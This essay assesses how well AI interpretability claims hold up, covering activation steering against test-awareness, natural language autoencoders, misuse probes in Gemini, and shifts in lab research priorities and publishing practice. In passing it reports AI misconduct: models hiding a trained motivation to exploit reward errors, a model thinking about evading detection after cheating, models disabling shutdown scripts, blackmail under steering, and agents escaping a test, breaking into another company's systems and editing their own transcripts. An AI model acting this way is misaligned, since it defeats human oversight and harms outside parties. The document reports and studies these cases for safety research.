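Nanda's favourite example of useful interpretability doesn't involve an SAE. By his account, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% when Anthropic tested it for misaligned behaviour, but it was also much better than its predecessors at recognising tests, so the score was hard to trust. Researchers took the difference in activations between prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted it from the model's activations while it worked. The model then seemed to stop treating the scenarios as tests, so the researchers could measure its behaviour again.

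The task was important and existed before the tool, so nobody had chosen it to make the method look good. The intervention also required almost no resources. The result doesn't support the more ambitious goal of reverse engineering the model, which Nanda says didn't help here. In his talk, he doesn't compare the intervention with other remedies, such as more realistic test scenarios, or with a random direction of the same size. Even so, interpretability helped to show that a 0% score is much less reassuring than it looks when the model recognises tests.

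### Activations translated into text

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, are a more elaborate tool for audits. Kantamneni, who had helped to lead the test of 113 tasks, is also one of the lead authors of the NLA paper. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of

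|h − reconstructor(verbaliser(h))|²

The finished NLAs recover 60–80% of the variation in the activations. The training rewards text that helps the reconstructor recover the activations, whether or not the text is true.

Anthropic found this useful when testing Claude Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's text repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the model were treating the user as a Russian speaker. This suggested a fault in the training data, which researchers confirmed when they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

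For a more systematic test, the researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that a team had trained to have a hidden motivation. Its training included text about a fictional Oxford study of errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The model then learned to exploit 47 of these errors, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal why it did so. An AI auditor succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting such errors.

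Anthropic's summary post, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that auditors with an NLA won 12–15% of the time without access to the training data. Auditors with other tools, including SAEs, won less than 3% of the time. This is a proper comparison on a task from earlier research, which the post calls a toy model of misalignment. The paper adds that when auditors could search the part of the training data containing the fictional study, searching alone worked well and the NLA gave no benefit. It also reports that NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours auditors found.

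The researchers placed both the NLA and the SAE at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model errors. Output from NLAs at a later layer mentioned individual quirks but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also extended the grading rules to count evidence from inside the model, which they thought had received too little credit under the old rules. The change is reasonable, but it probably helped the NLA. Anthropic built the tool, ran the auditors and wrote the rules. It has released trained NLAs for open-weight models, so outsiders can run their own comparisons.

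### What an NLA invents

NLAs regularly make things up. While Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a rabbit, the NLA's output included the words "Wearing my white jacket", which weren't in the text. For a passage about Korean history, the output named a source that the passage didn't cite. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than details, and that claims were more often true if they recurred over several tokens. False claims didn't become rarer with training. Readers can catch an invented quotation by checking the original text, but this won't reveal whether a thought was wrongly attributed to the model.

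Anthropic says this clearly in the post, so some of its other wording is surprising. The post's subtitle is "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". The post also says NLAs "revealed" Claude Mythos Preview thinking about how to avoid detection after it cheated on a task, while the paper says only that the explanations "suggest" this.

The post also says that, according to NLAs, Claude is aware of being tested when working on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of ordinary conversations. The researchers read explanations for 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if at least one explanation mentioned a test. If each explanation independently had a 0.6% chance of doing so, they would count 26% of transcripts by reading 50 explanations from each, and 45% by reading 100. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the choice of 50 arbitrary and warn that the percentages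 are useful only for comparisons.

The comparisons are fairly convincing. The measure generally fell when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. It also rose when they steered the model towards awareness of being tested, and fell when they steered it away. But in the blackmail scenario it missed some cases where the model had openly mentioned this awareness. The researchers also suggest that a linear probe, or asking the model afterwards, might detect the same awareness. They give reasons to prefer NLAs to asking, but a simpler method may be good enough.

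NLAs require a lot of compute. The main stage of training one for a 27-billion-parameter model took 16 high-end chips a day and a half. Each activation requires about 500 tokens of text, so using an NLA to read every token is impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Probes in a working product

The best evidence of everyday usefulness is for probes, a much simpler tool. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind has used the findings to deploy such probes in Gemini, its main commercial model. Probes cost less than the obvious alternative because they reuse activations that the model already computes. Having a language model read each prompt instead can double the cost of running the system.

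Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with three versions of Gemini 2.5 that read the same prompts. The best probes did about as well as the two stronger versions, Flash and Pro, and better than the weakest, Flash Lite, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The researchers also tried eight other sets of instructions for the language models and found no significant improvement, so it is less likely that badly written instructions held the models back. The most accurate system used both methods, though the error bars are wide. Its probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Flash.

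Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. Suppose ten tokens of a 10,000-token prompt are part of an attack and each scores 5, while every other token scores −1. The average is −0.994, so a probe that averages its scores misses the attack. One of the new designs uses the highest score instead, which is still 5. Multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks remained difficult, and the probes did little to stop attackers who adapted their prompts to evade them.

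False alarms are also a problem for any such system, and Kramár and colleagues gave them the most weight in their scoring. Even a detector with a high AUROC can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of other prompts will raise more than 100 false alarms for each attack it catches.

Google DeepMind tested its own probes on its own model, but it had a reason to find their faults because it had to decide whether to rely on them. The result supports using probes to detect something their makers have defined, with little compute. It doesn't show that anyone understands how Gemini represents a cyberattack, and it doesn't support SAEs.

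### Leads and certificates

The claims of usefulness have very different support:

| Claim | Who tested it | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Probes detect known kinds of misuse cheaply | Google DeepMind, on Gemma and Gemini | Well supported, except against attackers who adapt |
| SAEs detect known concepts better than ordinary probes | Smith and colleagues; Kantamneni and colleagues | Not supported |
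| SAEs steer better than simpler methods | Wu and colleagues; Jørgensen and Hansen | Possible with better feature selection, but not shown against prompting |
| SAEs turn up unexpected patterns | Smith and colleagues; Kantamneni and colleagues | Supported, though simpler methods can find some of the same patterns |
| Removing a test-awareness direction helps with audits | Anthropic, as described by Nanda | Supported by one important case |
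| NLAs help to find hidden motivations | Anthropic | Supported on one specially trained model |

Nanda and Engels each worked on several of the papers that test probes and SAEs, so there are fewer independent tests than papers. *AxBench* comes mainly from Stanford and reaches a similar conclusion about SAEs.

None of these results shows that a method can certify a model as safe. Templeton and colleagues describe a hope that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", which would show whether a model that looks safe in training will be safe in use. For that, a clean result has to mean something. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motivation, and has a tool that finds such motivations 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, then

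P(hidden motivation | nothing found) = (0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 8.6%

The clean result has barely changed the auditor's estimate. Repeating the audit helps less than one might hope, because a tool that looks at the wrong layer will probably fail every time. To bring the 10% down to 0.1%, a single audit would have to catch about 99% of hidden motivations. A tool that catches 15% can still be well worth using, because investigators can check whatever it finds, as Anthropic did with the mistranslated training data.

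## What companies later withdrew, narrowed or stopped pursuing

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both set out to reverse engineer their models as completely as possible, and both have since made that goal a lower priority. Neither company withdrew any results when it did so. A company can drop a plan even if every experiment behind it was sound, so it helps readers to check exactly what a company has revised.

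### Kinds of revision

A formal retraction is the most drastic change, because the publisher marks a paper as unreliable and nobody should cite its findings any more. A correction fixes a particular error, such as a wrong number, and leaves the rest of the paper unchanged. Authors can also change their wording between versions, as Gurnee and Tegmark did when they replaced "literal world models" with "basic ingredients of a world model".

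Sometimes a caveat appears only in a later publication. For example, Anthropic described a flaw in its Jacobian lens in October 2026, three months after publishing the paper. A company can also stop or reduce a line of research. That shows the company now expects less from the research or needs something else more, but it doesn't show that any particular result was wrong.

Formal retractions are likely to be rare in a self-published series, even if some of the papers are wrong. A journal's editor can retract a paper over its authors' objections, but Anthropic is both author and publisher of the Transformer Circuits Thread, so it would have to retract its own work. Outsiders would struggle to argue for a retraction because they can't inspect Claude's activations. Retraction would also be the wrong remedy for most overclaims, since the data are usually fine and only the wording overstates them.

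The series is also short. If two papers in every thousand deserved and got a retraction, then for the 35 interpretability posts on Anthropic's *Research* page,

P(no retractions among 35) = 0.998^35 ≈ 0.93

A clean record would therefore tell a reader almost nothing about the quality of the work.

### Google DeepMind lowers its hopes for SAEs

In April 2024, the main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were to scale sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to larger models and to do more basic science on them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that the team was less excited about improving SAEs and would explore other areas, at least in the short term. SAE probes had performed worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful requests.

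They wrote that this result alone would not have changed their priorities. Other groups had got poor results using SAEs for probing, steering and making a model forget dangerous knowledge. The few clear successes were mostly in niche or contrived settings. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't have been so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat simple methods. This pattern is better evidence than any single failure, but its strength depends on whether researchers chose suitable tasks.

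Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in an exchange reproduced under the announcement that even a perfect SAE, one that split activations into understandable parts and missed nothing, might not produce better probes. The DeepMind team had a similar doubt and wrote that it was now "a lot more confused" about what an ideal SAE should achieve on this test. Marks, whose employer has invested heavily in interpretability, also thought that researchers should lower their hopes for the whole field when an obvious method from outside it beats SAEs.

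The Google DeepMind team wrote in this announcement that it was "not committing to giving up on SAEs", so saying that it had abandoned them would be an overclaim. The team expected SAEs to stay useful for investigating mysterious failures, and found it extremely hard to tell their fundamental flaws from fixable ones. In December 2025 it announced Gemma Scope 2, a new edition of its public collection of SAEs and related tools.

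### The "pragmatic" strategy

On 1 December 2025 the team went further and gave up the aim of complete reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith, Nanda and colleagues propose working on problems that matter for the safety of future AI and measuring progress on "proxy tasks" that stand in for those problems today. One such task is finding a hidden goal that another team has trained into a model.

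Some of their reasons are about changes in AI. Newer models recognise tests, cheat and sometimes deceive, so researchers can study behaviour that was once hypothetical. But most existing interpretability techniques struggle with large models that work through long tasks in complicated environments.

The team also changed direction because it was disappointed by the progress of ambitious reverse engineering, including its own. SAEs still reproduce activations imperfectly, and the team sees no sign that this error will go away. When researchers disable one component, other parts of the model compensate, which makes ablations hard to interpret. The team says it made "significant tactical errors" in 2024, when it tried to improve how well SAEs reproduced activations without knowing how accurate they had to be to be useful. In his talk on the change, Nanda said he didn't think he had learned much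 in the first half of that year.

One investigation shows why simple methods appealed to the team. While Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer, the researchers told it that it would be shut down when it asked for the next problem, but they left the shutdown script where the model could disable it. Sometimes it did, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the prompt stated that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. The researchers didn't need to examine its activations. Their explanation may not hold for every model, since Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with that instruction.

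A commenter objected that this strategy could steer people away from the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin, for instance, couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world. Smith, Nanda and colleagues had already conceded that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs, and they say their team disagrees about how much of it to do. They want some of the field to continue doing undirected research, and they can't rule out that complete reverse engineering would work with more time and investment.

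### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year later, on 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic. The interpretability team had mainly pursued a long-term agenda "aimed at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models", but over the past year it had moved towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also begun to use different levels of abstraction to describe how models think, which doesn't always require breaking a network down into its smallest parts.

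Lindsey's first reasons concern Anthropic's current needs. He cites the finding that newer Claude models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" in such cases, and Lindsey considers this a natural question for interpretability.

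The announcement confirmed a gradual change that readers could have noticed earlier. By May 2026, Anthropic's web page about the team contrasted its early work on mapping mechanisms with its increasing use of those methods on real models. The team didn't drop its old tools, and in its June notes Anthropic still called SAEs "a valuable tool".

### Lower hopes or more urgent needs?

Critics could read these changes as an admission that the companies had promised too much, while more sympathetic readers could see them as a sensible response to better tools and to models that have started breaking into computers.

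Google DeepMind's team concedes that, strictly speaking, it is giving up on complete reverse engineering, and it answers the question "Aren't You Just Giving Up?" with "Maybe?" But it also thinks the new approach is a better way to make AI safe. The team denies that it changed course to prove itself useful to Google. Outsiders can't check this, but Stephen Casper and others outside the large AI companies had already argued for a similar approach, so commercial pressure isn't needed to explain the decision.

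Anthropic's case is less clear because Lindsey starts with urgent needs, not disappointment. But urgency alone doesn't explain the change. If the team expected to understand Claude completely within 18 months, the old agenda would be the obvious priority, because that understanding would be the best tool for investigating an attack. The new plan suggests that the team doesn't expect to do so that soon. *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese site 新浪网 (Sina), says researchers came to see complete reverse engineering as extremely difficult and perhaps impossible in the short term, but it quotes nobody saying so.

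Readers therefore have reason to be less confident in promises to understand models completely, especially within a few years, but no new reason to doubt that amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature made Claude talk about the bridge.

### Scoring Amodei's forecasts

Promises about the future are claims too, and readers can check them once enough time has passed. In his April 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that recent progress made him feel "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". Nobody can score a feeling, but he also made several more definite statements:

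| Amodei's statement | How firmly he put it | When it falls due | Record to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" | A company goal | "By 2027" | Not reached |
| Interpretability becomes an "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models | He would "bet strongly" on it if progress continues | April 2030 to April 2035 | Too early to judge |
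| Such checkups become a key part of testing the most capable models | "Likely" | No date | Partly true |
| Interpretability provides the "smoking gun" evidence that AI is dangerous | The "most likely route" | No date | Mostly against him so far |

The 2027 goal is the hardest of these to judge. "By 2027" could mean before January 2027, which leaves less than a month, or by the end of that year. Amodei doesn't define "reliably" or "most", or say which problems count. On any ordinary reading, Anthropic hasn't met the goal yet. Even with its natural language autoencoders, auditors without access to the training data usually missed the hidden motivation in a specially trained model. Sina (新浪网) reports that Anthropic doesn't consider methods that monitor activations reliable enough to be a main safeguard, though they can already catch some problems that other methods miss.

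Nanda has doubts about the goal itself. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes him as saying he is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little".

People who quote Amodei's 2027 date usually leave out some of his hedging. He presented the date as a goal, so missing it wouldn't mean he had forecast badly. His actual bet allowed 5–10 years, and he worried that AI was advancing too quickly for interpretability to have even that long.

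The checkups partly exist. Smith, Nanda and colleagues report that in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, removing a direction for test-awareness led to misaligned behaviour in roughly 8% of cases. They raise an important alternative explanation: the direction might also contain something related to misalignment, so that removing it caused the behaviour rather than revealed it. They don't think this happened here. Even if they are right, this result covers one question about one model, much less than the wide-ranging "brain scan" Amodei described.

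The "smoking gun" forecast has done worse. In April 2025 Amodei wrote that nobody had evidence of dangerous behaviour emerging naturally in AI models. There is such evidence now, but much of it comes from what models did and wrote. In July 2026 AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, worked from about 1,300 transcripts. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them.

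The same incident supports Amodei's argument that interpretability is needed. The agents had looked for ways to edit their own transcripts, and METR judged that they had edited parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Amodei could also reply that a break-in doesn't prove a general intention to gain power, and he thought looking inside models would help most in identifying such an intention.

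To score a forecast properly, a reader needs a probability, a deadline and a test that settles the outcome. The Brier score is a common measure:

score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If we take "bet strongly" to mean 85%, Amodei will score about 0.02 if the "MRI for AI" arrives by April 2035 and 0.72 if it doesn't. Someone who said 50% would score 0.25 either way. One forecast isn't enough to judge anyone by, but an executive who makes such predictions every year soon builds up a record.

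Anthropic already does something close to this for other safety goals, archiving past ones in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. In February 2026, for example, it set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all participants in its public reward programme combined. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and the company stated "moderate confidence". It reported success in October. Anthropic judged the result itself, but readers can compare it with the original goal.

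An interpretability goal in the same form might be: "We are 70% confident that by 31 December 2027, auditors who inspect activations will find at least 60% of the faults another team has planted in 20 models, and report faults in at most one of 20 unaltered models."

### Where to find revisions

Companies announce results more prominently than revisions, so readers have to look for the revisions. On arXiv, the main public server for research in this field, each paper's page lists all its versions with their dates. Readers can compare the first and latest abstracts in a few minutes. The title and conclusion are also worth checking, because authors often change them when referees or critics object.

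Company web pages usually have no version history, but the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of many of them. A reader can use these to compare a summary post's original text with its current text. A change may only fix a typo, but removing "all" or adding "some" revises the claim, even if the company didn't announce it.

Monthly updates and forum posts are the best places to find changes that companies don't add to the original paper. Anthropic explained the problem with its lens in its October notes, which readers of the July paper could easily miss. Google DeepMind's change of mind about SAEs is easy to follow because the team stated its goals in one informal update and its disappointment in another. The group has published recent updates as the Google DeepMind Language Model Interpretability team, without the word "mechanistic", which may be another small sign of change.

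Later papers on the same subject are useful too, especially their introductions and limitations sections. Researchers with a new method want to explain what was wrong with the old one, so they may describe its faults more frankly than its inventors did. They also have a reason to exaggerate those faults, so it helps to check whether the new paper measures them.

### Why a visible correction should raise trust

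A correction should lower a reader's confidence in the corrected claim, but it should often raise confidence in the author's other claims, because it shows that the author looks for mistakes and reports them.

Suppose two companies each make 100 claims, of which 20 are wrong. The first finds and corrects 15 of its mistakes, and the second corrects two. Among the claims that remain uncorrected,

first company: 5 / 85 ≈ 6% wrong

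second company: 18 / 98 ≈ 18% wrong

A reader who simply counted corrections would trust the wrong company.

The argument assumes that both companies make about the same number of mistakes. If 60 of the first company's claims were wrong and it still corrected three-quarters of them, 15 of its remaining 55 claims would be wrong, or 27%. Many corrections can therefore mean careful checking or careless research. It helps to find out who noticed the mistakes, because a company that finds its own deserves more credit than one that waits for outsiders to prove them.

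Google DeepMind's March 2025 post reported a disappointing result about the team's own main line of research and gave reasons why the test might have been unfair. When the forum's curators featured the post, one praised it for reporting negative results and for seeming "pretty well-calibrated about the extent of the update". The team had a lot to lose by publishing this result, which makes its favourable reports about other methods, such as its probes for Gemini, somewhat easier to believe.

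## Which publishing and review practices improve calibration

A correction helps only after an overclaim has reached readers. Researchers have proposed many ways to prevent overclaims before publication but have rarely tested them in interpretability. The best evidence comes from health research and psychology, where researchers have counted exaggerations in hundreds of press releases and run a randomised trial.

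### Press releases about health research

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) investigated where exaggeration enters the news. They collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the journal articles behind them, and 668 news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went beyond the article, for example if a press release said that wine causes cancer when the article reported only that wine drinkers have more cancer.

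| Kind of exaggeration | Share of relevant press releases | News that exaggerated when the press release did | News that exaggerated when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims from correlations | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Claims about people from non-human research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists here mostly exaggerated when a university had done so first. This doesn't prove that press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because press officers and journalists may have independently exaggerated the same findings. Exaggerated press releases got slightly more coverage (57% against 50% for causal claims), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

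Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with press releases from 2014 and 2015. The link held for causal claims (82% against 16%) and for non-human research, but not for advice. They suspect exaggerated advice is too hard to define. Under their rules, a press officer who added a sensible warning not to eat too much chocolate could count as exaggerating. They also cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated press releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage, so exaggeration may sometimes help attract it.

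*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial with nine British press offices, which sent the researchers 312 press releases just before publication. The researchers randomly assigned the releases to four groups. For the first, they suggested matching the headline and main claim to the evidence, with "may cause" or "is linked to" for observational studies and plain causal language for experiments. For the second, they suggested adding a sentence about whether the study could show cause and effect. The third got both suggestions, and the fourth, a control group, got only a trivial change of wording. The press offices could refuse the suggestions.

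News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when Adams and colleagues had tried to align the press release with it, and 52% otherwise. For the main claims in news stories, the figures were 62% and 60%, which is no clear difference. The gap was much larger when the researchers sorted press releases by what they actually contained. News claims matched the evidence 67% of the time if the press release's claim did, and 39% if it didn't. But this comparison wasn't randomised, so something else about the well-worded press releases may explain the gap.

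The randomised groups differed so little partly because the press offices rejected many suggestions, and partly because most of the control group was already cautious. Among press releases on observational studies, about 91% had a cautious main claim with the intervention and 82% without it. If good wording really improves news claims by 28 percentage points, a nine-point difference between the groups would produce an effect of only about

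0.09 × 28 ≈ 2.5 percentage points

The trial found two. That fits a large effect of wording, but it also fits no effect at all.

In the randomised comparison, 55% of press releases got into the news whether or not the researchers had tried to align them with the evidence, so there is no sign that careful claims put journalists off. But when a press release stated whether the study could show cause and effect, only 20% of news stories included that caveat, compared with almost none when the release left it out. A company that wants readers to remember a limit should therefore put it in the main claim, because most people who hear about the result second-hand will never see a separate disclaimer.

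Publicity about the problem may help too. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, compared press releases from the first half of 2014 with those from the first half of 2015, just after the original study of health news had attracted wide attention. The share that overstated causation fell from 28% to 13%, though the researchers warn that this could be natural fluctuation.

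All these results could apply less to AI companies than to universities. The press offices in the trial had agreed to take part, and many were already improving. An AI company can also profit from an overclaim that brings no extra news coverage, if investors or customers believe it. And many people read a company's posts or watch its videos with no journalist in between.

Matching a summary post to its paper also doesn't prevent overclaiming if the paper itself overclaims. In the 2020 study by Bratton and colleagues, an estimated 40% of 168 peer-reviewed articles based on correlations already made causal claims. Companies do have the advantage of employing both the researchers and the people who write the posts, so they can fix a sentence without negotiating with anyone outside.

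### Deciding to publish before anyone knows the result

Psychologists have tried a more radical remedy, the registered report. Researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before collecting data. If the referees approve, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and over 300 journals have adopted it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025).

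Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. The 96% is hard to believe because, even if every hypothesis were true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, a common target, would find support only 80% of the time. Researchers probably leave many negative results out of the ordinary literature or present them as positive.

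The difference between 44% and 96% may overstate what the format achieves, since researchers may choose it for hypotheses they doubt. *Preregistration in practice* describes two comparisons with smaller gaps, 64% against 79% and 48% against 66%, but both included studies with registered plans that hadn't been refereed. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers and rated the registered reports as more rigorous and about equally novel. Chambers and Tzavella (2021) review the early evidence favourably but say that the format isn't a universal solution.

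Registered reports would be easy to cheat on in interpretability. A psychologist who needs 200 volunteers can't discreetly run the study before registering it, but an interpretability researcher can often run a steering experiment in an afternoon and register it afterward. If the model is private, outsiders have no way to find out. Much of the research is also exploratory and begins without a hypothesis to register.

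The format would suit the second stage of a project better. For example, after Anthropic found that swapping "France" for "China" redirected Claude's answers, it could have registered a test on numbers, months and animals and promised to report the results for every category in the summary post. Readers would then have learned that the swaps failed every time for numbers.

### Referees and invited experts

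Academic interpretability researchers mostly publish at machine-learning conferences, where a few anonymous referees read each paper. Referees can spot a missing baseline and make authors tone down a conclusion, but they don't reliably ask for the assumptions behind a causal claim. Lin and Liu cite a paper from the 2023 ICLR conference on how GPT-2 Small predicts whom John gave the milk to. The paper presented a circuit without stating what had to be true for the patching experiments to identify it.

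The effect of conference review on wording is unknown, though organisers have measured how consistent its decisions are. In 2021 the conference NeurIPS gave 882 submissions to two committees, which reached different accept-or-reject decisions on roughly 23% of them. Testing whether review improves calibration would require comparing the claims in submitted drafts with those in the published versions.

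Invited commentary lets readers see some of that process. Anthropic chose the commentators on its J-space paper, which is a weakness, but they changed the research. Dehaene and Naccache put their discussion of later findings in a different typeface, so readers can tell which experiments came after their first draft. One of these experiments used a test from psychology in which people have to avoid an obvious answer. The researchers gave Claude a passage that hinted at France and asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from the early part of the workspace hardly affected Claude's ability to name the country, but when Claude was asked for a different one, it answered "France" or something similar about five times as often.

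Nanda divided the paper into four claims (scientific, methodological, practical and philosophical) and judged each separately, which other reviewers could also do. He accepted the first two, was partly persuaded by the practical claim that the lens is useful, and declined to judge the philosophical comparison with a global workspace. He also called it a "fantastic paper", but that verdict alone would have been much less informative to readers.

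The commentaries were about the paper, and Anthropic still published the post with the sentence about Claude losing its "higher-order cognitive functions". Anthropic could ask experts to check the post as well, and let a critic such as Hoel choose one of them. If it published the draft the experts first saw, outsiders could measure what the experts' comments changed.

### Notices, predictions and thresholds

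Anthropic asks readers to treat its informal notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. This takes no effort and lets the team share small results. In a note from May 2026, Anthropic tested whether a feature's connections to later features help predict which of several similar features will change a model's answer. A model ranked the candidates in ten groups. On a scale where perfect ranking scores 0 and guessing averages 0.5, adding information about the connections improved the score from 0.446 to 0.355. The team calls the improvement modest and says the problem is far from solved, which is about the right level of confidence for a test on ten groups.

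However, people can easily quote a result without the notice above it. The same note reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 resorted to blackmail when researchers amplified a "desperation" feature. Someone who sees only that result on social media won't know it comes from preliminary notes. The health studies suggest that most retellings would drop the warning, though nobody seems to have checked this for Anthropic's notes.

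Public predictions, such as the ten that Casper made about Anthropic's SAE paper, guard against hindsight bias. In the J-space commentaries, Butlin and colleagues write that neither they nor the Anthropic team expected the results, while Nanda writes that he already suspected models had such a "cognitive space". If all of them had written down probabilities beforehand, readers could judge how surprising the findings were to experts. Predictions can't show whether an experiment was sound, and their value depends on what the forecaster chooses to predict.

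Researchers can also fix a threshold for success before they analyse their data. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four thresholds for an explanation of a small network that tracks nested brackets. On one test, the network's outputs differed from the correct algorithm's by 1.74 times the limit, and McCann reported a near miss. Without a threshold, McCann could easily have called the match excellent.

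The other three tests show how researchers can weaken a test without changing its threshold. One was certain to succeed because McCann had built the explanation from the network's own weights. The other two required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of changing the network's parts. The originally planned prediction method gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59, so McCann replaced it with one that is mathematically guaranteed to match the measurement. McCann openly acknowledges in the paper that these successes are trivial. When McCann applied the explanation to separately trained copies of the network, where it could fail, the correlations were only between 0.52 and 0.69. Readers should therefore check whether researchers fixed both the measurement and its threshold in advance.

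### Letting outsiders look for mistakes

Anthropic released code for the Jacobian lens, which allowed others to find a flaw in the method and correct it within months. Released code exposes bugs and hidden choices, and an open-weight demonstration lets people try their own examples instead of the company's. Neither can show that the company ran the experiment on its private model correctly. This single case is also weak evidence of how often releasing code leads to a correction.

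A blind audit tests whether a method works when its users don't know the answer. One team plants a fault in a model, and another tries to find it without being told what it is. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could use the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

Blind audits make it much harder to choose a flattering example afterwards, and they produce a success rate that a company can put in its announcement, as Anthropic later did for natural language autoencoders. But planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and a team may succeed for reasons unrelated to the tool, such as by searching the training data. Audits also need to include some unaltered models, because otherwise a team could get a perfect success rate by reporting a hidden objective in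 every model.

A blind audit would be more convincing if someone outside the company planted the fault and kept it secret until the auditors had submitted their answer. The company could take part without publishing its weights, since its own staff could search for the fault.

### A disclosure rule and a checklist

Lin and Liu want conferences to add a disclosure rule to their submission forms. The abstract would have to state whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association, and name the strategy that supports any causal claim, such as patching. The main text would contain a numbered list of assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each. Authors would have to test each core assumption, show how the results change if it is wrong, or say what finding would count against it. They would also discuss what remains of their conclusion if the assumptions fail.

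For the GPT-2 circuit, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every route by which the model picks the right name and that patching doesn't switch on a route the model wasn't using. A referee with the list would have known to ask about the second assumption, which Makelov and colleagues later questioned.

Joshi and colleagues offer a shorter checklist with seven items, which is easier for a reader to use. Consider an invented abstract:

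> Language models represent whether a user is angry. In an open-weight model, a probe on layer 20 detects anger in customer emails with 94% accuracy. Removing the probe's direction cuts the share of replies that apologise from 60% to 35%. We have therefore found the mechanism by which language models respond to anger.

| Item on the checklist | Answer for this abstract |
|---|---|
| What did the researchers measure? | The probe's accuracy, and how often replies apologise with and without the direction |
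| Which rung does the method reach? | Association for the probe, intervention for the removal |
| Which rung does the claim need? | The top rung, because of "the mechanism" |
| Does the method reach the claim's rung? | No, so the authors need more evidence or weaker wording |
| Which alternatives remain? | The direction may respond to swearing or capital letters, and other parts of the model may also produce apologies |
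| What did they vary to test robustness? | Nothing that they mention |
| Where does the result apply? | One model and one kind of email, not "language models" |

A better version of the abstract would keep all the numbers and be hardly longer: "In one open-weight model, a probe on layer 20 detects anger in customer emails with 94% accuracy. Removing the probe's direction cuts the share of replies that apologise from 60% to 35%. We have not tested whether the direction responds to anger or to rude language."

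Lin and Liu's rule would go further and require researchers to say what would change their minds. They might list the assumption that the direction represents anger rather than rudeness, and test it on emails that are furious but polite. If the probe missed those emails, the conclusion would cover only rude language.

Both proposals catch mismatches between wording and method. They don't catch false data, and they don't help much when authors pick one result from hundreds without saying so. Neither Joshi and colleagues nor Lin and Liu have tested whether authors who follow their advice write better-calibrated papers.

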